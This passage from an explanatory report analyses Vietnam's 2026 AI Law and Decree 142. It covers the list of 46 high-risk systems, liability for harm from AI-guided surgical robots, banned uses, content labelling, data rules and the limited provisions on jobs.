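The high-risk list was late. On 2 July 2026 the government's online newspaper, Báo Điện tử Chính phủ, announced in *Danh mục hệ thống trí tuệ nhân tạo có rủi ro cao* (2026) that Deputy Prime Minister Hồ Quốc Dũng had signed it as Decision 33/2026/QĐ-TTg. The list covers 46 systems and took effect on 15 August, as Báo Pháp Luật Việt Nam's *Công bố danh mục 46 hệ thống AI rủi ro cao* (2026) reported. The rule on outside certification therefore applied to no systems for the law's first five and a half months. But the general definition of high risk was in force throughout, so providers should in principle have been assessing new high-risk systems themselves.

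The list of high-risk AI systems covers six fields, according to the state broadcaster VOV's *Ban hành danh mục hệ thống AI rủi ro cao* (2026): education, ethnic affairs and religion, health, banking, legal proceedings and transport. Báo Xây dựng's *31 hệ thống AI lĩnh vực giao thông vận tải* (2026) reports that transport accounts for 31 of the 46 systems, ranging from the control of self-driving vehicles to traffic signals. The other five fields share the remaining 15. The amount of outside checking that results from the law will depend on how many of the 46 systems need a certificate, which the total does not show.

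Energy is not among the six fields. A power company's AI system for switching its network very likely fits the general definition of high risk, but if the list is exhaustive, the company does not have to do a conformity assessment. The law leaves unclear whether an unlisted system can be high-risk. Báo Đại Đoàn Kết's *Danh mục hệ thống trí tuệ nhân tạo có rủi ro cao* (2026) reported that the decision also sets criteria for identifying high-risk systems, and these may provide an answer.

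The same newspaper reported that the decision has its own compliance timetable for systems already running before 15 August 2026. This helps companies that launched a system between 1 March and 15 August, because Article 35 gives them no extra time. But a prime minister's decision ranks below a statute, so it presumably cannot excuse them from duties the law itself had imposed since March.

The portal came last. The ministry opened it on 28 August 2026, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026). It accepts risk classifications, system registrations, applications for supervised trials and reports of serious incidents, and publishes the results of assessments and penalties. The law had required providers to send their notices through this portal since 1 March. For almost six months, a provider with a new medium-risk chatbot had to use a website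 that was not yet officially open, unless the ministry had arranged some other channel. The committee had warned about this sort of gap, which affected ordinary products as well as dangerous ones.

By December 2026 the detailed rules, the list and the portal were in place, but the general grace periods for older systems were still running. When the first of these periods ends on 1 March 2027, providers will have had the portal for six months.

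## Liability, banned uses, labels, data and social effects

The committee also wanted the bill to cover harm, misuse, data and the effects of AI on society more fully. The minister did not answer these requests in any reported speech. The AI Law has a clearer rule on who pays for harm, but the rule is hard on hospitals and other deployers. The law contains almost nothing on jobs.

### Who pays for harm

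The committee argued that AI can repeat and amplify a human mistake, while lawyers around the world still disagree about AI's own legal responsibility. Ninh Gia reported that the committee expected disputes between providers, deployers, users and integrators (firms that build AI into larger systems), especially over cross-border services. The committee asked the ministry to specify how responsibility is divided among them, including foreign suppliers. It also wanted the law to distinguish between intentional wrongs, unintentional wrongs, and errors caused by technical limits that nobody could have foreseen.

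According to VietNamNet, the November bill already treated damage from a high-risk AI system as damage from a "source of extreme danger", a Civil Code category that includes motor vehicles and explosives. Providers and deployers both had to compensate victims even if they were not at fault, unless a Civil Code exemption applied.

Suppose a hospital follows the rules when using an AI-guided surgical robot, but the robot still injures a patient. Under the bill, the patient could have claimed from the hospital or the company that supplied the robot, and neither could have avoided liability by proving it had been careful. Under Article 29 of the text the National Assembly (Quốc hội) passed, the hospital pays. It can recover the money from the provider, the developer or anyone else involved only if they have agreed to that. A large hospital group may negotiate such a clause, but a district hospital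 buying on standard terms probably can't. Article 14 encourages providers and deployers to take out liability insurance but does not require it.

The rule is convenient for the patient, who has one nearby defendant and doesn't need to work out which component failed. But the hospital can't repair the robot's software, and a provider whose contracts rule out reimbursement has less financial reason to prevent faults than it had under the bill.

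If the provider broke the law, for example by skipping the conformity assessment, Article 29 requires it to compensate for the damage under ordinary civil law. Someone then has to show what the provider did wrong. Inspectors can demand logs and training data and must publish their conclusions, so the patient's case may depend on whether they investigate.

The no-fault rule also covers fewer systems than the bill's drafters probably expected. The government issued Decree 142, the AI Law's main implementing rules, on 30 April 2026, two months after the law took effect. VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026) explains that under the decree a system is high-risk only if it is on the prime minister's list. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reads the list the same way, which settles the earlier doubt about unlisted systems such as a power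 company's switching software.

The list of high-risk AI systems has only two healthcare entries, according to Vietnam Briefing's *46 High-Risk AI Systems to Face Enhanced Regulatory Oversight in Vietnam*: AI-assisted surgical systems, and surgical robots that intervene directly or control treatment equipment. A diagnostic system that only reads scans fits neither entry. If it misses a tumour, the patient has to rely on ordinary civil law, regardless of how carefully the hospital used the system or how serious the harm is.

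Article 29 has two exemptions from the no-fault rule. The hospital doesn't pay if the patient's own intentional fault caused all the damage, or if the damage occurred in an emergency or through force majeure, generally an event that nobody could foresee or overcome. Only these exemptions reflect the distinctions the committee wanted. The rule mentions the victim's intent but does not separate deliberate, careless and unforeseeable failures by the companies involved. General civil and criminal law already distinguishes intent from negligence, so the omission matters most for technical faults. A hospital could argue that an unforeseeable software error is force majeure. If courts accepted this, patients would lose much of their protection, because the rule exists for harm that happens despite proper use.

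If someone hacks the robot, however, the hacker must pay, and the hospital or provider shares liability only if it was at fault for letting the hacker in. Victims can rarely find a hacker, so in practice the patient would have to prove that the hospital or provider had poor security. On the most natural reading, this leaves a patient injured by a hacked robot worse off than one injured by a robot that malfunctioned.

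### Foreign providers and fines

The AI Law mostly gives officials someone to contact at foreign suppliers. Article 14(6) requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to have a contact point or a fuller presence in Vietnam, but it does not make the contact point liable for damage. If a Vietnamese hospital deploys a foreign company's robot, an injured patient can claim from the hospital, but the hospital may have to enforce its contract with the company abroad. In a case close to the one the committee was worried about, a foreign company runs a high-risk system itself and sells the service online. The company is then probably the deployer as well, and the victim may have to pursue it in another country.

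*Vietnam Artificial Intelligence Law* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) listed the local-presence duties among the points the government still had to clarify. According to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), Decree 142 did not clarify them, so it remains uncertain how they apply to cross-border services.

The bill's fines would have given the state more power over large foreign companies. Besides the ceiling of 2 billion dong for organisations, VietNamNet reported a ceiling of 1 billion dong for individuals and a fine of up to 2% of global revenue for repeat violations. The AI Law sets no amounts and leaves administrative penalties to the government. VCI Legal's list of the subjects covered by Decree 142's eight chapters does not include penalties, so the fines need separate rules.

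A draft decree for the related digital technology industry, also by the Ministry of Science and Technology, suggests how low the fines could be. It caps fines for organisations at 200 million dong, a tenth of the AI bill's ceiling, according to Index.vn's *Draft regulation proposes maximum administrative fines of up to 200 million VND*. A fine of that size would be negligible for a global technology company. No account of the committee's report mentions a request to lower the fines or remove them from the law.

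### Banned uses

The committee wanted a longer list of prohibited acts so that the authorities could identify violations early, from research to use. It also wanted the list to cover both the companies that build AI and the people who misuse it. Ninh Gia quoted the committee as saying that the dangers had "already become present in everyday digital life".

The bill banned AI systems for four purposes: illegal acts, seriously harmful deception using fakes, exploitation of vulnerable groups, and fabricated content that severely threatens national security. Article 7 of the AI Law keeps all four bans, although the ministry removed the "unacceptable" risk level that had covered them. It also bans misusing or hijacking an AI system to break the law or infringe other people's rights, which covers ordinary users. Other clauses ban disabling human control of a system and removing compulsory labels.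 Press summaries of the bill don't mention these clauses, but the bill may have included them.

| Ban the committee requested | Closest rule in Article 7 |
|---|---|
| Political incitement and threats to national security | Bans fake content that could seriously endanger national security or public order |
| Manipulation of votes and elections | Does not name elections, but bans using AI for acts that other laws forbid |
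| Fake content for fraud | Bans deliberate and systematic deception that does serious harm |
| Fake content that insults people | Bans misusing AI to infringe other people's legitimate rights |
| Fake content that causes division | Has no specific rule, unless the content seriously endangers public order |

Leaving out elections probably makes less difference than it seems, because Article 7 also forbids using AI to do what other laws prohibit. Suppose someone clones a candidate's voice and tells voters that their polling station has moved. One recording may not be "systematic" deception or seriously endanger public order, but Article 7 would still forbid it if election law already forbids tricking people out of voting. The AI Law does leave a gap where no other law applies. For example, if a campaign used AI to send every voter a different but accurate message, the law would not treat this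 as election manipulation.

The narrower wording also makes the ban harder to apply to satire or criticism. Anh Huy reported that the committee wanted to ban fake content made to cause division or for "other bad purposes", a phrase officials could apply to either. Article 7 mostly requires serious harm or a breach of some other law. This gives political speech only limited protection, because Vietnam's criminal code already punishes propaganda against the state.

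Penalties for fake content may come from a different ministry, the Ministry of Public Security. In May 2026 it proposed stricter measures against false AI-made content in a draft decree on cybersecurity and personal data, according to Viet Nam News' *Using AI, deepfake technologies to create and spread fake news* (2026).

### Labels

The committee supported labels on AI-made or AI-edited images, video, audio and text, which would let people recognise such content and help authorities trace violations. But it wanted reasonable technical standards and exemptions, and suggested "invisible labels" for televisions, refrigerators and washing machines with built-in AI, to keep manufacturers' costs down.

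The bill required labels on content that imitated real people or events and could mislead, and on any AI-generated content used for communication, advertising, propaganda or public information. Article 11 of the AI Law drops the second, broader rule and divides the remaining duties between providers and deployers. Providers must put machine-readable marks in AI-generated audio, images and video. Deployers must tell the public about AI-made or AI-edited content, including text, if it could cause confusion about whether people or events are real. They must also put an easily recognisable label on audio, images and video that simulate a real person or recreate a real event. Films and artworks can carry this label in a way that doesn't spoil them.

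The bill would have required a travel company to label an AI-generated picture of an imaginary beach in its advertising. The AI Law requires the provider of the image generator to put an invisible mark in the picture, but the travel company must add a visible notice only if the picture could mislead people, for example by passing for a real resort. Harmless AI-written text needs neither the mark nor the notice.

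The ministry therefore adopted something like the committee's invisible labels, but for media content, and wrote no special rule for household devices, most of which hardly need one. A washing machine that uses AI to choose a cycle produces no pictures or sound recordings to mark. If it holds conversations, its provider must make sure users know they are talking to AI. A television that sharpens the picture with AI is a harder case, because Decree 142 extends the marking duty to edited content. However, Tilleke & Gibbins note that the decree exempts certain technical edits, which may well include sharpening.

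The decree lets providers use metadata, digital signatures or watermarks to comply, and lets deployers choose how to display their labels, according to MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026). VCI Legal says the duties applied from 1 May 2026 with no grace period. That is hard to reconcile with Article 35 of the law, which gives systems in operation before March 2026 at least a year to comply.

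### Data and the security of AI infrastructure

The committee proposed a core principle that data for AI must be "correct, sufficient, clean, live, unified and shared". This would mean that agencies keep their records accurate, complete, free of duplicates and up to date, store them in common formats and share them with each other. The committee was concerned that scattered data would hold back research and development.

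Article 17 of the AI Law does not include the principle, but it applies much of it to data held by the state. Ministries and provincial authorities must keep their AI databases up to date, connect them to a national AI database and meet standards for quality and security. The prime minister will list datasets for essential fields, with priority for subjects such as health, farming, and the Vietnamese and ethnic minority languages. The national AI database is one of 20 on an official list that took effect on 19 May 2026, according to Nhan Dan's *Artificial intelligence included in the list of 20 national databases*.

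Private companies have much more freedom. The law only encourages them to share data, on terms they agree with the recipient. Providers of high-risk systems must manage the quality of their data, but only as far as the system's purpose requires and their technical capability allows. This duty is more workable than the committee's principle would have been as a binding rule. A company that trains a model on last year's medical records can check that they are accurate, but it can't keep them "live" without retraining the model.

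The committee asked for mandatory principles to protect national AI infrastructure from attack, takeover and large data leaks. Article 16 requires that infrastructure to be safe and its operators to follow security standards when they connect it and share its resources. The article doesn't specify any defences, such as backups or regular security tests. It also requires important AI applications in essential fields, which the prime minister will list, to run on national infrastructure. This gives the state more control over them, but one successful attack could disrupt many services at once.

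A decree was to add more detail. Article 38 of the ministry's February 2026 draft required those who manage AI infrastructure and data to apply technical safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Technology opened consultation on Decree No. 2026/ND-CP*. The final decree also has rules for what happens after an attack. Tilleke & Gibbins report that providers and deployers must send a first report within 72 hours of an urgent serious incident, or within five working days of any other serious incident.

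### Jobs, privacy and culture

The committee expected AI to affect employment, privacy, culture and ethics, and was especially concerned about vulnerable groups. VJST reported that the committee wanted principles for assessing AI's social impact and measures to respond to the changes. According to Ninh Gia, it also wanted workers to get retraining and help finding new jobs wherever the use of AI could cause mass layoffs or replace low-skilled workers. Nam Anh reported that deputies had also asked for clarity on jobs.

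Article 27 of the AI Law requires social-impact assessments only for AI in government and public services, so a factory that replaces 500 workers with AI would not have to write one. An agency must write a report if its system is high-risk or significantly affects human rights, social fairness or the public interest. For example, a provincial office that uses AI to rank applications for ethnic minority benefits would have to write one, since such systems are on the high-risk list. The report covers the risks, the agency's controls and how people can supervise the system and intervene. The agency must publish it, except for state secrets, business secrets and personal data.

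The AI Law has no rules on layoffs or on retraining people who lose their jobs. Its training provisions cover schools, universities and AI specialists. Under Vietnam's 2019 Labour Code, an employer whose new technology threatens many jobs must draw up a plan for its workforce, and must give priority to retraining existing staff if it has new positions. The code doesn't help workers much if there are no new positions, and the committee seems to have had that situation in mind.

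Privacy has stronger protection, mainly through other laws. Article 7 bans using data for AI in breach of the personal data rules. Those rules require their own impact assessment, which private companies must also carry out. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, Decree 142 lets a provider use that assessment in place of the AI classification dossier or as part of it. This partly restores the single filing that the ministry offered in October.

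The law relies on general principles for culture and ethics. Article 4 requires AI activity to respect Vietnamese cultural values, and Article 26 requires the minister to issue a national ethics framework. Public bodies must follow the framework when they use AI, while the state only encourages companies to do so.
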